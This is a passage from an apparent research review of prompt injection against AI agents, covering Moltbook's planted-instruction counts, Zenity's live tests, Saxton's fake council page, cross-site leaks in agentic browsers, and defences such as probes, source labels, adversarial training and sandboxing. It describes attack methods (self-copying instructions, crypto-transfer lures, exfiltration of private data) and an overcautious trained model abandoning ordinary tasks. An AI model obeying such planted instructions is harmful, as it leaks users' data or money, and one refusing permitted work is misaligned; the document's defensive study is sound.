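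On an ordinary forum, a planted instruction usually stays in the attacker's comment, but on Moltbook an agent that read the comment could repeat the instruction in its own post. Other agents would then read it from an account unconnected to the attacker, and deleting the original would not remove the copies. Tran warns that one planted instruction could spread through a whole network this way. *AgentWorm* (2026) showed that planted instructions can copy themselves from one OpenClaw agent to another.

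Agents can also copy bad behavior from each other without being told to. *Got a Secret?* (2026) describes simulated communities in which agents disclosed private details after other agents did. In one thread, the opening post asked for nothing sensitive, but early replies included a name, an age, an employer and health information. Agents that replied later added family and personal history that nobody had requested.

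Owners can write rules to guard their agents against hostile posts. Under one rule set in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), a study of agents on Moltbook, the agent must not follow instructions in other agents' posts and, when in doubt, must not act. But rules are not always enough. In *Got a Secret?*, agents under pressure from a hostile participant leaked details despite explicit instructions to leave them out.

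There is little evidence of long cascades on Moltbook. Athni (2026), in *Emerging Risks of AI-to-AI Interactions in Health Care*, writes that agents there "blindly reinforced" misleading statements across whole threads, but the source cited for this swarm-like behaviour is an opinion article published two days after the site opened. By contrast, *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) found that the influence of human prompting faded quickly as agents replied to each other, halving in less than one level of replies. An instruction to copy the post containing it might last longer than a topic of conversation, but no published study appears to have followed one across the site.

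### Counting the attacks

Riegler and Gautam (2026), two researchers at the Norwegian research institute Simula, published the first count three days after Moltbook's launch. Their *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* examined 19,802 posts from the first 72 hours and flagged 506, or 2.6%, as attempts to give instructions to AI readers. The busiest account wrote 60 of them. Its posts asked agents for upvotes and followers, which would do far less harm than emptying a mailbox.

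The report also attributes 61% of "API injection" attempts (17 of 28 comments) to a single account. These comments are in a separate category from the 506 posts. Tran turns this into a claim that one actor was responsible for most of the prompt injection on Moltbook, but the busiest account wrote only 12% of the flagged posts.

Keane found a higher rate in a larger sample, with 13,799 injections among 137,014 posts and comments, or 10.07%. The paper gives a rate of 18.85% for an earlier sample, but the counts it reports, 4,209 injections among 47,735 items, work out to 8.8%. Dividing by the posts alone or the comments alone doesn't produce 18.85% either.

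The error matters because Keane attributes a supposed fall of almost half in the rate to a single account, which produced 27% of the early injections and inflated the first figure. By the paper's own counts, the rate rose slightly. The account did raise the early rate, which would drop to about 6.6% without its 1,137 items. But Keane also puts the account's share of the larger sample at 3.1%, or roughly 430 items, fewer than in the first sample. That makes no sense if the second sample is an expansion of the first, as described in the paper.

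Keane's definition of an injection is also broad. It includes promotional posts, which made up about a sixth of the early total. Software searched for keywords and was calibrated with a manual check of 500 items. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) instead scored posts for wording that might prompt another agent to act, which could include honest instructions for fixing a bug. In *When Agents Talk* (2026), the security company 10a Labs used a language model to sort posts from the site's first seventeen days into benign, toxic, manipulative and malicious.

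| Study | What it counted | Sample | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | Malicious posts, including scams and attempts to steal credentials | 228,684 posts | 1.48% |
| Riegler and Gautam | Posts with instructions aimed at AI readers | 19,802 posts | 2.6% |
| Keane | Keyword matches, including promotion | 137,014 posts and comments | 10.07% |
| 10a Labs | Malicious, manipulative or toxic posts | 228,684 posts | 18.28% |
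| *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* | Posts with wording that might prompt action | 39,026 posts | 18.4% |

The lowest figure is probably the best guide to serious attacks, because a cybersecurity expert reviewed the posts that the model had marked as malicious. The two figures near 18% measure different things, so they don't confirm each other. Most of what 10a Labs counted was manipulative rhetoric, such as flattery and appeals to fear, and the company acknowledges that its software may have labelled too much as manipulative.

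A share of posts is also a poor measure of what agents read. When Zenity studied the site, cryptocurrency spam arrived in the main forum so fast that an ordinary post stayed among the newest fifteen for less than a minute. An agent that checked every half hour would miss nearly all ordinary posts there. But some posts stayed at the top of the popular list for more than 17 days, and agents fetched them repeatedly. An instruction planted in one of those posts would reach more agents than a thousand planted in the main forum.

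### Did agents obey?

These counts don't measure what agents did after reading the posts. 10a Labs says it did not try to measure whether agents were compromised. Riegler and Gautam call the manipulation techniques "effective", but their data consist of posts, comments and votes, which can't show whether an agent ran a command or gave away a password.

Zenity tested this on the live site by publishing posts that linked to a harmless page, which logged each visitor's IP address. In less than a week, the page received more than 1,600 visits from over 1,000 addresses in more than 70 countries. Zenity also found agents republishing variations of its posts, which is some evidence of spread, though Zenity gives only a few examples.

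This is the best public evidence that posts on Moltbook could steer agents, but it has limits. Zenity treats each address as one agent, even though one agent can use several addresses and several agents can share one. Some visits may have come from programs that open every link they find, a problem that also complicated the eleven-day experiment on Monperrus's website. Opening a link is also normal for a reader, so it is weak evidence of steering. Zenity argues that the same method could have delivered far more harmful instructions. That is true, but the visits don't show whether agents would have followed them.

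In Zenity's own laboratory tests, agents running on GPT-5.2 and on Claude models largely ignored posts with crude planted instructions, and skipped or even downvoted posts that looked like spam. The test therefore shows only that agents would follow an interesting link, not how many would send money.

Zenity Labs' *Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild* describes an account that tried to get money from agents. It drew attention with a dramatic post, while its other posts contained instructions to transfer cryptocurrency. Some agents recognised the trap and warned others in the comments. Zenity could not verify that any agent had paid.

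Outside Moltbook, agents have done much more for strangers than open a link. In tests reported in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), people who did not own the agents asked them to run commands, transfer data and retrieve private emails. The agents complied with most of these requests, especially those that looked harmless. One refused to organise a meeting, treating the request as suspicious, but revealed the other person's private email address in the process. These people addressed the agents directly, so the results may not apply to posts that an agent reads in a feed. Still, they are a reason not to assume that Moltbook's agents were safe just because nobody has documented a theft.

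### One operator, many accounts

In early February, the cloud security company Wiz found that Moltbook had left its database exposed. According to Tran, 17,000 people owned about 1.5 million agent accounts, an average of roughly 88 each. Riegler and Gautam had recorded one post with 315,446 upvotes, more than 18 for every owner. They could not tell whether the votes came from real agent activity, manipulation or both.

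Some of the manipulation was blatant. On 31 January, two accounts published 7,179 posts, including 4,999 in a single minute. 10a Labs thinks one operator probably controlled both. About a quarter of the posts contained planted instructions to give upvotes and follows. One of the two accounts was the busiest in Riegler and Gautam's list. *The Moltbook Illusion* found that four accounts produced 32% of all comments, about 12 seconds apart.

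Smaller efforts are harder to spot. Zenity controlled the accounts behind 14 of the 35 upvotes on one of its test posts. An agent that saw the total could not tell how many were Zenity's. Such false support could mislead an agent much as bought reviews or a one-sided feed can. Nobody has measured whether manufactured agreement on Moltbook changed what any agent did for its owner.

People also passed off their own posts as the work of agents. An owner could tell an agent exactly what to post, and anyone who knew the site's commands could post without an agent. Wiz's Gal Nagli said there was no way to verify whether a post came from an agent or a person, according to Fortune (2026).

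Moltbook went offline for 44 hours in its first days and reset every agent's access key, which offered a way to estimate how much humans were directing the agents. *The Moltbook Illusion* had already sorted accounts by their posting rhythm, since an agent on a timer posts at regular intervals and a person's prompts disrupt them. Accounts with signs of human influence made up 87.7% of those that came back first, as one would expect if their owners were actively directing them. According to Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, Riegler later said Moltbook resembled a sophisticated crypto scam in which humans manipulate the bots.

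It makes little difference to an attacker's victim whether a person or an agent wrote the post, but it matters a lot for the common idea that Moltbook showed agents attacking each other. Most of the documented trouble looks like familiar spam and fraud, aimed at agents instead of people.

A platform can look at how accounts behave together instead of what they write, as with fake reviews. *MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compiles a record of Moltbook activity over time to help detect groups of agents that coordinate their comments and upvotes.

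### What changed afterwards

The exposed database was a more direct danger than any planted instruction. It let an outsider pose as any agent and edit any post, so an attacker could have inserted instructions into the popular posts that agents were already rereading. Moltbook fixed the flaw with help from Wiz.

In February it also tried to keep people from posting by adding a garbled puzzle that a language model can solve faster than a person. 10a Labs points out that a person can simply give the puzzle to a model. Riegler and Gautam saw no apparent limits on posting in January, but by the time of Zenity's experiment, a new account could post only once every two hours, and repeating a post led to a suspension. These rules would have stopped the flood of 31 January, but Zenity got around them by using more accounts.

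Meta announced its purchase of Moltbook on 10 March and hired both founders. Within days, Moltbook had new terms of service that made users fully responsible for what their agents do, according to Digital Today. The terms assign responsibility after an agent obeys a planted instruction, but they don't prevent the agent from obeying it. Moltbook also began to distinguish accounts verified by a human owner. In June it listed 206,839 of these among 2.9 million registered agents, or about 7%. Verification makes it harder to run many fake accounts, but a verified agent can still repeat something harmful it has read.

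The number of posts on the site grew much faster than the number of agents writing them. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) describes an earlier collection of some 2.2 million posts by 175,036 agents. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026, revised in October) analysed more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents.

OpenAI hired OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, in February (Fortune, 2026), and a foundation now develops the software, which reached version 2.0 in August. No one appears to have repeated Zenity's test since then, so it is unclear whether today's agents are any harder to steer through a post. Owners can limit the harm from a hostile post by giving the agent that reads Moltbook no access to email, files or money.

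## Which reading habits and training make a model harder to redirect?

Developers can change what a model reads from a web page and train the model to treat it with more suspicion. Neither measure limits what an agent can do once it is fooled, so their value depends on how often they prevent that. The simplest step is to remove text that a person viewing the page could not see.

### Removing text that people cannot see

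On 15 September 2026, Saxton put a fake council page about bin collections online and planted six instructions in it. Five were hidden from visitors, and the sixth was a visible note addressed to AI assistants. The instructions included running a command, emailing Saxton's configuration files to an outside address and saying that a £52 subscription was free.

The software that turned the page into text kept the words in the page's code but ignored the styling that decides which of them appear on screen, so four of the six instructions reached the model as ordinary text, alongside the collection days. The other two, in a code comment and an image's written description, were dropped only because the software doesn't count either as page text.

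Saxton asked about the bins from a phone, through a scheduled job, and through a research agent that could run commands and send email. All three gave the right price, reported the four instructions as untrusted text, and carried out none of them. This is a good result for one page and one set-up, but Saxton does not rely on it because the next page will have different wording.

*PhantomLint* shows how a filter can catch hidden text regardless of how it was hidden. The tool first searches a document for passages that resemble instructions to an AI. It then renders the small area where each passage should appear, runs text recognition on the image, and looks for words that are in the document but not in the image. It found the planted text in all 26 of its synthetic test documents, and its false-alarm rate was about 0.092% on 3,402 documents. A tutorial that discusses prompt injection doesn't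 trigger it, because the suspicious words are visible.

The tool's first step compares passages with a list of ten English phrases, so it may miss text that uses different wording or another language. A filter could skip that step and delete all hidden text, but legitimate pages also hide text, such as collapsed menus and answers that open on a click.

Even a perfect filter of this kind would have left Saxton's visible note in place, and it would probably miss most planted comments too.

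### Marking who wrote what

An agent's software can often identify text as a comment, even if the agent can't recognize that the comment is hostile. The page's code contains clues, such as "Reviews" headings and the names developers give to parts of the page, but converting the page to plain text can remove them.

Marking each passage with its source requires a rule for which text counts as a stranger's. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) calls a region user-generated if anyone other than the site's operator can change what it displays. By this definition, the time on a forum post is user-generated because the poster chose when to post, but the site's "created" label before it is not. The definition is strict because a single missed region lets an attacker's text reach the model that makes decisions.

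Site owners could supply the labels. Nikolić and colleagues labelled GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit by hand and needed only 15 to 30 rules per site. For sites without labels, they had a language model infer them from the page's code after removing the content, so that a comment's text could not affect its own label. The inferred labels closely matched those people had assigned.

Prismata, a defence by Villa, Tan and colleagues, labels a page from the outermost elements inwards. Its labelling model is given one element and the elements that enclose it, but not what is inside or beside it. Once the model labels a box as reviews, everything inside inherits that label and cannot gain more trust. Prismata then removes content that the task doesn't need, makes the rest of the strangers' content read-only, and disables buttons unrelated to the task.

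In the main tests, this cut successful attacks from 85.5% to 0.7% of runs. Without an attack, the agent completed 26.6% of tasks, down from 29.9%. However, software enforced the labels, so the result doesn't show that a model would follow labels if it only read them.

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested that weaker form of marking on Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba. The technique, called spotlighting, wraps outside content in text markers, which an attacker can imitate. The tests used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks in which an agent uses software tools instead of a browser. Spotlighting reduced the average success rate of five fixed attacks from 33.3% to 29.1%. Against an attack that imitates a chat's own formatting, it reduced the rate only from 46.2% to 45.7%.

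*Origin Is All You Need* (2026) proposes building source labels into the model itself. Each piece of text carries its label through all the model's layers, and the label limits how strongly text from one source can influence the processing of text from another. Further training teaches the model what each label means. The application assigns the labels separately from the text, so a commenter cannot forge one by writing it in a comment.

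The application still has to assign each label correctly. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that labelling schemes generally trust whatever the user types, so if someone tricks the user into pasting a stranger's text into the request, that text is labelled wrongly. Even a correct label offers little protection against lies, since a fake review of headphones looks the same in the page's structure as a real one.

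### Ranking instructions

A label is useful only if the model treats the labeled text accordingly. Developers therefore train models on an instruction hierarchy, in which the developer's and user's requests outrank anything the model reads while carrying them out. If a review contains a command, the model should continue with the user's task rather than follow the command.

OpenAI trained this ranking into GPT-OSS-20B, a small model from 2025 that anyone can download. He et al. found that fixed attacks still succeeded against it in 47.3% of AgentDojo tests. An automated attacker that could revise its text about 250 times succeeded on 37 of 40 tasks. These results show that a model trained on the ranking can still be easy to hijack, but not how much the training helped, because the researchers had no version of the model without it.

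Another measure, which requires no training, is to repeat the user's request after the outside content so that the model reads it last. On Qwen3-4B, this cut the success rate of the fixed attacks from 33.3% to 17.1%, a much larger reduction than spotlighting achieved. On Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, the rate fell from 13.5% to 6.6%. The number of ordinary tasks that Qwen3-4B completed barely changed, but Llama's completion rate fell by about four percentage points.

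### Training on attacks

Developers also train models on example attacks. Anthropic plants instructions in simulated web pages and uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to teach Claude to recognise and refuse them. When it released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, an attacker with 100 attempts in each test environment had a success rate of 8.0% against the model alone, compared with 13.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Opus was also the more capable model, so the training may not explain the whole difference.

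Google does something similar with Gemini, according to *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026). The company collects new attacks from its own testers, outside researchers and public reports. It checks them for duplicates, uses AI to generate variants, and keeps some of the results out of training for testing. Gavish reports that attacks now succeed less often but gives no figures.

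Generating variants can be less useful than it sounds, as He and colleagues found in November 2026. They ran two automated attack generators against Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. They then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies against three attacks that neither had seen.

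The copy trained on the larger collection was easier to hijack. In the worst of the three tests, the attacker succeeded against it on 19 of 40 tasks (47.5%), compared with 11 of 40 (27.5%) against the copy trained on the smaller collection. Zorz (*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, 2026) notes that the researchers chose those 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them, so the rates would be lower on ordinary tasks.

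He and colleagues repeated the comparison with a second model and a second training method. The larger collection produced the weaker agent in three of the four comparisons, but in every comparison except the first, the difference was only one or two tasks out of 40. The finding therefore rests mainly on one pair of agents. Both agents had been trained, so the finding doesn't show that training made the model worse than it was before.

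The researchers' explanation is that many of the attacks were near-duplicates. Once a generator finds a technique that works, it can keep earning its reward by reusing it. Both generators had checks to encourage variety, but these measured wording, and RL-Hammer passed its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. An agent trained on thousands of rewordings of one technique may learn to resist it but remain vulnerable to others.

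To test this, He and colleagues used a language model to describe how each attack worked, then scored how well the techniques in each collection explained a set of unseen attacks. On a scale from 0 to 1, RL-Hammer's collection levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B, and PISmith's also levelled off early. The researchers' own generator, which earned a bonus for techniques it had not used before, reached about 0.60. Nobody checked the scores against human judgement, and the researchers don't claim that a lack of variety was the only cause.

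Their own collection was the largest of the three, with 8,299 attacks, and it produced the most resistant agents. So a large collection does not make training less effective if it covers many techniques. For Google's method, it matters how much the AI-generated variants differ from one another. Gavish mentions a duplicate check for newly discovered attacks but not for the variants made from them.

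Training can also make an agent overcautious. After He and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to copy correct responses to RL-Hammer's attacks, the share of ordinary tasks it completed fell from 40.2% to 15.5%. It probably learned to stop whenever a page contained something that looked like a command, as many harmless pages do. Their full method, PIPETTE, avoids this by also rewarding the parts of a response that keep the agent on the user's task.

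The table shows results for Qwen3-4B on AgentDojo, averaged over the five fixed attacks. PromptGuard and PIGuard are probes, which check incoming content for planted instructions before the model acts on it.

| Defence | Attack succeeded | User's task completed under attack | User's task completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 44.5% | 61.9% |
| Markers around outside content | 29.1% | 43.3% | 57.7% |
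| User's request repeated | 17.1% | 49.1% | 60.8% |
| PromptGuard | 10.3% | 25.5% | 63.9% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% | 63.9% |
| PIPETTE training | 0.5% | 57.9% | 64.9% |

PIPETTE did best in every column of a comparison run by its own developers. Attackers that could revise their text succeeded more often against it, on up to 10% of the 40 harder tasks across three other models. The two probes stopped many attacks, but they discarded everything they flagged, including information the agent needed. An attacker who only wants to spoil a rival's listing might therefore succeed by getting it flagged.

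### How much do probes miss?

*WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), first released in October 2025, was an early test of probes on the kinds of content web agents read. It collected 991 malicious and 2,707 harmless pieces of text, along with images and screenshots, and ran twelve probes on them.

The best detector for text was a prompt to OpenAI's GPT-4o asking whether a passage contained a malicious instruction. It caught 96% of the planted instructions in one set of web-page texts, but only 61% of those in forum comments and issue reports. The comments and reports contained only 84 planted instructions, so the true rate could be from about 50% to 71%. When the researchers reworded these instructions to avoid detection, the rate fell to 36%, compared with 70% for the original wording in the same run.

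No probe caught more than about 8% of any group of texts that contained no explicit instruction, such as misleading form fields and image captions. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding elsewhere in the test that probes depend heavily on recognising commands.

A model can detect an attack in one form and almost always miss the same attack in another. GPT-4o flagged 75% of deceptive pop-ups when it saw them in screenshots but only 1% when it read them as text. It also detected the planted comments more often in screenshots, flagging 93%. It missed some altered images in both forms because the changes were too small to see.

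GPT-4o is now an old model, and *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives much more recent evidence. Researchers at Perplexity and Purdue University collected planted instructions from pages that a browser agent in real use had read between September 2025 and September 2026. They rewrote the surrounding pages to protect privacy but left the instructions unchanged. They then made a clean copy of each page so that a probe could not score well just by learning which topics or layouts tend to come with attacks.

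The benchmark has 38,675 of these pairs, including 6,488 based on an older benchmark. The instruction appears in user-generated content in about a quarter of them, and 5,326 pairs are forum pages. The researchers tested sixteen existing models as probes on 9,175 pairs. They also trained small probes, called BrowseSafe-Guard, on the other pairs.

The table shows some of the results. The missed shares are approximate and are calculated from the accuracy and false-alarm figures that Chen and colleagues report. Markdown is a simplified text format that keeps headings and links.

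| Probe | Page view | Attacks missed | Clean pages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | HTML | 2% | 1.4% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard | Markdown | 6% | 7.4% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard | Accessibility tree | 8% | 5.8% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard | Screenshot | 7% | 6.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | HTML | 3% | 14.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | HTML | 20% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HTML | 89% | 1.4% |

GPT-6 Astra missed few attacks but wrongly flagged about one clean page in seven. Claude Opus 5.5 raised far fewer false alarms but missed about one attack in five. BrowseSafe-Guard did better than both on HTML and costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, roughly a hundredth as much as the cheapest frontier model tested.

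BrowseSafe-Guard had an advantage because its training pages came from the same collection as the test pages. The whole benchmark may also be easier than the open web, because the selection process would have excluded planted text that no model recognises. A page entered the collection only if Perplexity's probe or a list of suspicious patterns flagged it and several AI models then agreed that it contained an attack.

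A probe's score depends on which of the four page views it runs on, even though the researchers checked that each instruction was present in all of them. GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, missed about 10% of attacks in the accessibility tree but about 75% in screenshots. GPT-OSS-20B caught 74% of attacks in its best text view and 88% when an alarm in any of the three text views counted as a detection. Running a probe on several views would catch more attacks but also add false alarms.

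Much less is known about how detection varies by language. In 24.4% of the pairs, the page and the instruction share no language, usually because the instruction is in English and the page is not. The benchmark contains 3,210 Russian pages but only 708 Russian instructions. Chen and colleagues record these languages but don't publish detection rates for each one, so a probe with a good overall score could still be poor at catching a planted comment in Russian or Japanese.

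### Why rare attacks produce many false alarms

The effect of a 1% false-alarm rate depends on how rare attacks are. As an invented example, suppose a company's agents read 100,000 pages, of which 20 contain planted instructions. The company's probe catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of clean pages.

- The probe flags 19 of the 20 pages with planted instructions.
- It also flags about 1,000 of the 99,980 clean pages.
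- Of roughly 1,019 alarms, 19 are real, which is fewer than one in fifty.

A user whose agent reads 200 pages a week would get about two false alarms a week and meet a real attack about twice a year. Most people would soon dismiss the warnings. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would help a great deal, but about five out of six alarms would still be false.

Chen and colleagues saw something similar when they collected their pages. After removing duplicates, they had about 1.09 million pages that Perplexity's probe or the list of patterns had flagged. The AI models that reviewed these pages found an attempt to redirect an agent in only 58,036, or 5.3%. The probe had flagged about 603,000 pages, so even if those included every real case, about nine in ten were flagged wrongly.

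False alarms also accumulate within a page when a probe checks each comment separately. Liu and colleagues combined several probes and got a false-alarm rate of 2.48% per comment. Their pages averaged 6.7 comments, so if errors on different comments are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on a page is 1 − (1 − 0.0248)<sup>6.7</sup>, or about 15.5%. For a thread with forty replies, the same calculation gives 63%.

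The response to an alarm therefore matters as much as the alarm itself. When Chen and colleagues connected BrowseSafe-Guard to an agent running on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and blocked every page it flagged, the agent's completion rate on clean pages fell from 97.9% to 91.2%. Anthropic's probes instead change how Claude behaves after an alarm. For Opus 4.5, an early version of these safeguards lowered attack success only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while an improved version lowered it to 1.4%.

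Blocking also gave limited protection against an adaptive attacker. With eight attempts per task, the attacker succeeded on 60.4% of tasks when the Gemini agent had the probe and 78.9% when it didn't. With 64 attempts, the figures were 84.2% and 93.6%. Nearly all the successful attacks on the protected agent used pages that the probe had not blocked. A commenter on a real forum would find it harder to make dozens of attempts against the same agent, but could practice on a copy of the product first.

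### Habits that a test can check

An instruction such as "be careful with web content" is hard to test because almost any behaviour could count as careful. Developers can test more specific habits by checking what an agent did. The amount of evidence for four such habits varies.

*An agent should treat page content as evidence and never as authority.* A review may change which headphones an agent buys, but it should never give the agent a new task. To test this, a developer can run the same errand on a clean page and on a copy with a planted instruction. The agent fails if it takes any action in the second run that doesn't help fulfil the user's request. The pairs in *BrowseSafe++* suit this test because each includes a user task and a description of what the attacker wants. PIPETTE trains agents to use page content as a source of facts for the user's goal but not as authorisation for another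 goal. It teaches this rule together with other checks, so nobody has measured the rule's separate effect.

Returning to the user's request before each action is the habit with the best experimental support. PIPETTE trains the agent to look for instructions in the latest content and then check that every planned action serves the user's request. He et al. tested Qwen3-4B with and without these checks against an attack that imitates chat formatting. Training that only rewarded good outcomes had already reduced attack success from 46.2% to 3.6%, and the checks reduced it further to 2.4%, a difference of five tests out of 420. The checks had a larger effect on how often the agent completed the user's task under attack, which rose from 45.5% to 56.9% of runs. Repeating the request in the input also helped, without any training. A developer can test the habit by asking the agent to record which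 part of the request each action serves and having someone else check the record against the actions.

Saxton's agents all reported suspicious text, which gives the user a chance to step in. The test for this habit is whether the agent's final message mentions the planted text. But reporting offers little protection by itself, because a model can recognise an attack and still obey it. Chen and colleagues asked fifteen models to classify pages and, separately, to carry out tasks on them. In 74% of the cases where a model followed a planted instruction during a task, the same model had identified the attack when asked to classify the page. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the instruction on 19.7% of pages, compared with 1.6% for GPT-6 Astra.

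Those figures overstate the danger somewhat. The agents were told to finish everything without stopping for confirmation, and even a partial step towards the attacker's instruction, such as a change of tone, counted as following it. In another part of the study, where the attacker had to achieve the whole goal, the original instructions succeeded against Sonnet 5 on only 2.1% of tasks. Even so, a model that can spot attacks when asked may not look for them during its work unless prompted, which is another argument for a check before each action.

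One such habit is *opening only the links the task needs*. A developer can test for it by comparing the addresses an agent opened with those the errand required. The habit would have interrupted several of the published hijackings, including Brave's attack on Comet, in which Comet was asked to summarise one Reddit page and went on to open Gmail. No experiment covered here isolates the habit's effect. Prismata comes closest by disabling links and buttons outside the task, but it also does several other things, and the model doesn't get to decide whether to follow those links. The rule is hard to apply when the task is open-ended. On the headphones errand, an agent has no reason to open the user's account settings, but it does need to visit shops it has never seen, and one of them may be fake.

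## What can sandboxing and permissions prevent when the model is fooled?

Sandboxing limits what an agent can reach or change, so that a fooled model can do little harm. Unlike a probe or better training, it doesn't depend on recognising the attack. If an agent has no access to the user's mailbox, a hostile comment can't make it forward the user's email.

### Three kinds of access that are dangerous together

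*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) identifies three capabilities that together let an attacker steal a user's data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of them prevents the theft. For example, an agent that reads only trusted text never receives an attacker's instructions.

The agent's ability to send data out is the hardest of the three to remove, because almost any connection can carry it. A web request, an image loaded from another server, or a link the user clicks can all contain stolen text in the address. Willison lists more than a dozen AI products that researchers had attacked this way since 2023, and says the vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, mostly by blocking the channel the attack had used.

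Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a rule for developers. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- it processes untrustworthy input
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change something or communicate with the outside world

Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it covers actions as well as leaks, which matters for an agent that shops. In the Bankrbot theft, the attacker only needed to cause a transfer and didn't have to learn any secret.

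The headphones errand needs all three properties, since the agent reads strangers' reviews, has the user's card and address, and places an order. Meta would allow it only under supervision, such as a person approving each action. Meta's example is a travel assistant that asks the user to confirm every booking or payment and can't visit web addresses it has composed itself. A research assistant, by contrast, may read any page and fill in any form, but works in a browser that contains none of the user's logins. An agent can also change configuration partway through a session. For example, it might browse the open web first and gain access to internal systems only after losing the ability to communicate.

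An agent with only two of the properties can still cause harm. The Remoteli.io bot had no private data to leak, but strangers could make it post threats under its owner's name. Meta also warns that the rule doesn't prevent lesser harms, such as false information in an agent's answer.

### A browser rule that agents can bypass

The same-origin policy, which did not stop Brave's attack on Comet, prevents scripts on one site from reading another site's data. A page's origin consists of its protocol (such as HTTPS), host name and port number. The policy also applies when one page displays another inside a frame, as many sites do with advertisements, so neither page can read the other's contents.

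An agent can often read both. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) of the University of Washington tested what seven products allowed their agents to do. They ran the tests in January and February 2026, using pages they had put on separate domains.

In one possible attack, a user asks the agent to summarise a page that contains a frame from another site. Planted instructions make the agent include the frame's contents in the summary and type the summary into a form that sends it to the attacker. A malicious advertisement in a frame could also steal from the page around it. This second attack is more worrying because sites with private data often refuse to appear inside another site's page.

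Roesner and Kohlbrenner carried out the theft in both directions on ChatGPT Atlas in agent mode. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet also let the agent read the frame and type into the page, but their models refused the researchers' simple instructions. At least one refusal mentioned a rule against following instructions in web content. In those three products, the separation between sites therefore depended on the model's resistance to prompt injection.

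| Product | Reads frames from other sites | Reads other sites' open tabs | Types into pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, agent mode | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No |
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

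Edge, Brave and Firefox were protected because their agents were designed not to receive text from frames or type into pages. Firefox was the strictest. Its agent received nothing from a page until the user clicked a button, which sent the outer page's text in a prompt the user could see. Copilot in Edge could read every open tab without asking, but it couldn't enter the contents into a form.

These agents were safer mainly because they could do less, and none of them could have bought the headphones. An update can remove that protection. Gemini couldn't type into pages until Google released its Auto Browse feature in late January, so Chrome would have been among the safer products in a slightly earlier test.

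*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that a better-written instruction would work on Comet, which the earlier study had left open. In the test, the user first had the agent do something on a page with private information, such as a bank account or an inbox, and then gave it a harmless task on a second site. The second site contained a planted instruction to write down what the agent had seen on the first. Comet, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, leaked the exact information in 92 of 150 runs, and Atlas did so in 99 of 150. The pages were imitations with invented data. On the imitation Reddit pages, where the attacker controlled only a post or a comment, Comet leaked the information in 18 of 30 runs and Atlas in 20 of 30.

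The agent didn't have to reopen the first site, because the information was still in its context. Starting a new session before reading a forum would therefore have helped, but closing the bank's tab would not.

Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends extending the same-origin policy to agents, and Wang and colleagues built a version called SOPGuard. SOPGuard labels everything the agent reads with its origin and copies those labels to any text the agent writes using that material. If the agent tries to enter labelled text on a different site, the browser stops and asks the user. SOPGuard eliminated the leaks in their benchmark, slowed the agent by 2% to 6%, and had no significant effect on how many tasks it completed.

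However, origins are too coarse to distinguish a stranger's Reddit comment from the user's private Reddit messages, so SOPGuard would not stop an agent from copying the messages into a public reply. Many legitimate tasks also require moving data between sites. An agent that looks up an address in the user's email and enters it at a checkout would trigger the same warning as one following a thief's instruction, and the user would have to tell the two apart.

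### Fewer logins, fewer sites and fewer exits

Logged-out browsing keeps most private data out of the agent's reach. All seven products in the Washington study read pages as the logged-in user saw them, although Atlas's agent mode did so only after the user switched to a logged-in state. That setting persisted, so turning it on for one task left it on for the next. Logged-out mode works well for comparing headphones but not for buying them through an existing account.

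A separate browser profile gives partial protection. It has its own cookies and saved passwords, so a user could create one for the agent and log in only to two shops. With such a profile, the agent in Brave's attack on Comet would have found no open Gmail account. The profile doesn't protect the shop accounts, however. In Zenity's demonstrations on Atlas, it could have kept the agent away from the victim's WhatsApp contacts, but the agent would still have been able to change the delivery address on Amazon.

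Site permissions apply a similar limit inside one profile. Chrome's "Agent Origin Sets" are meant to restrict the agent to sites related to its task. Roesner and Kohlbrenner point out that it is unclear how Chrome decides which sites are related, or whether hostile content could influence the decision. Claude for Chrome blocks some sensitive categories of sites entirely, such as banking. But people want agents to handle their email, which can be just as sensitive.

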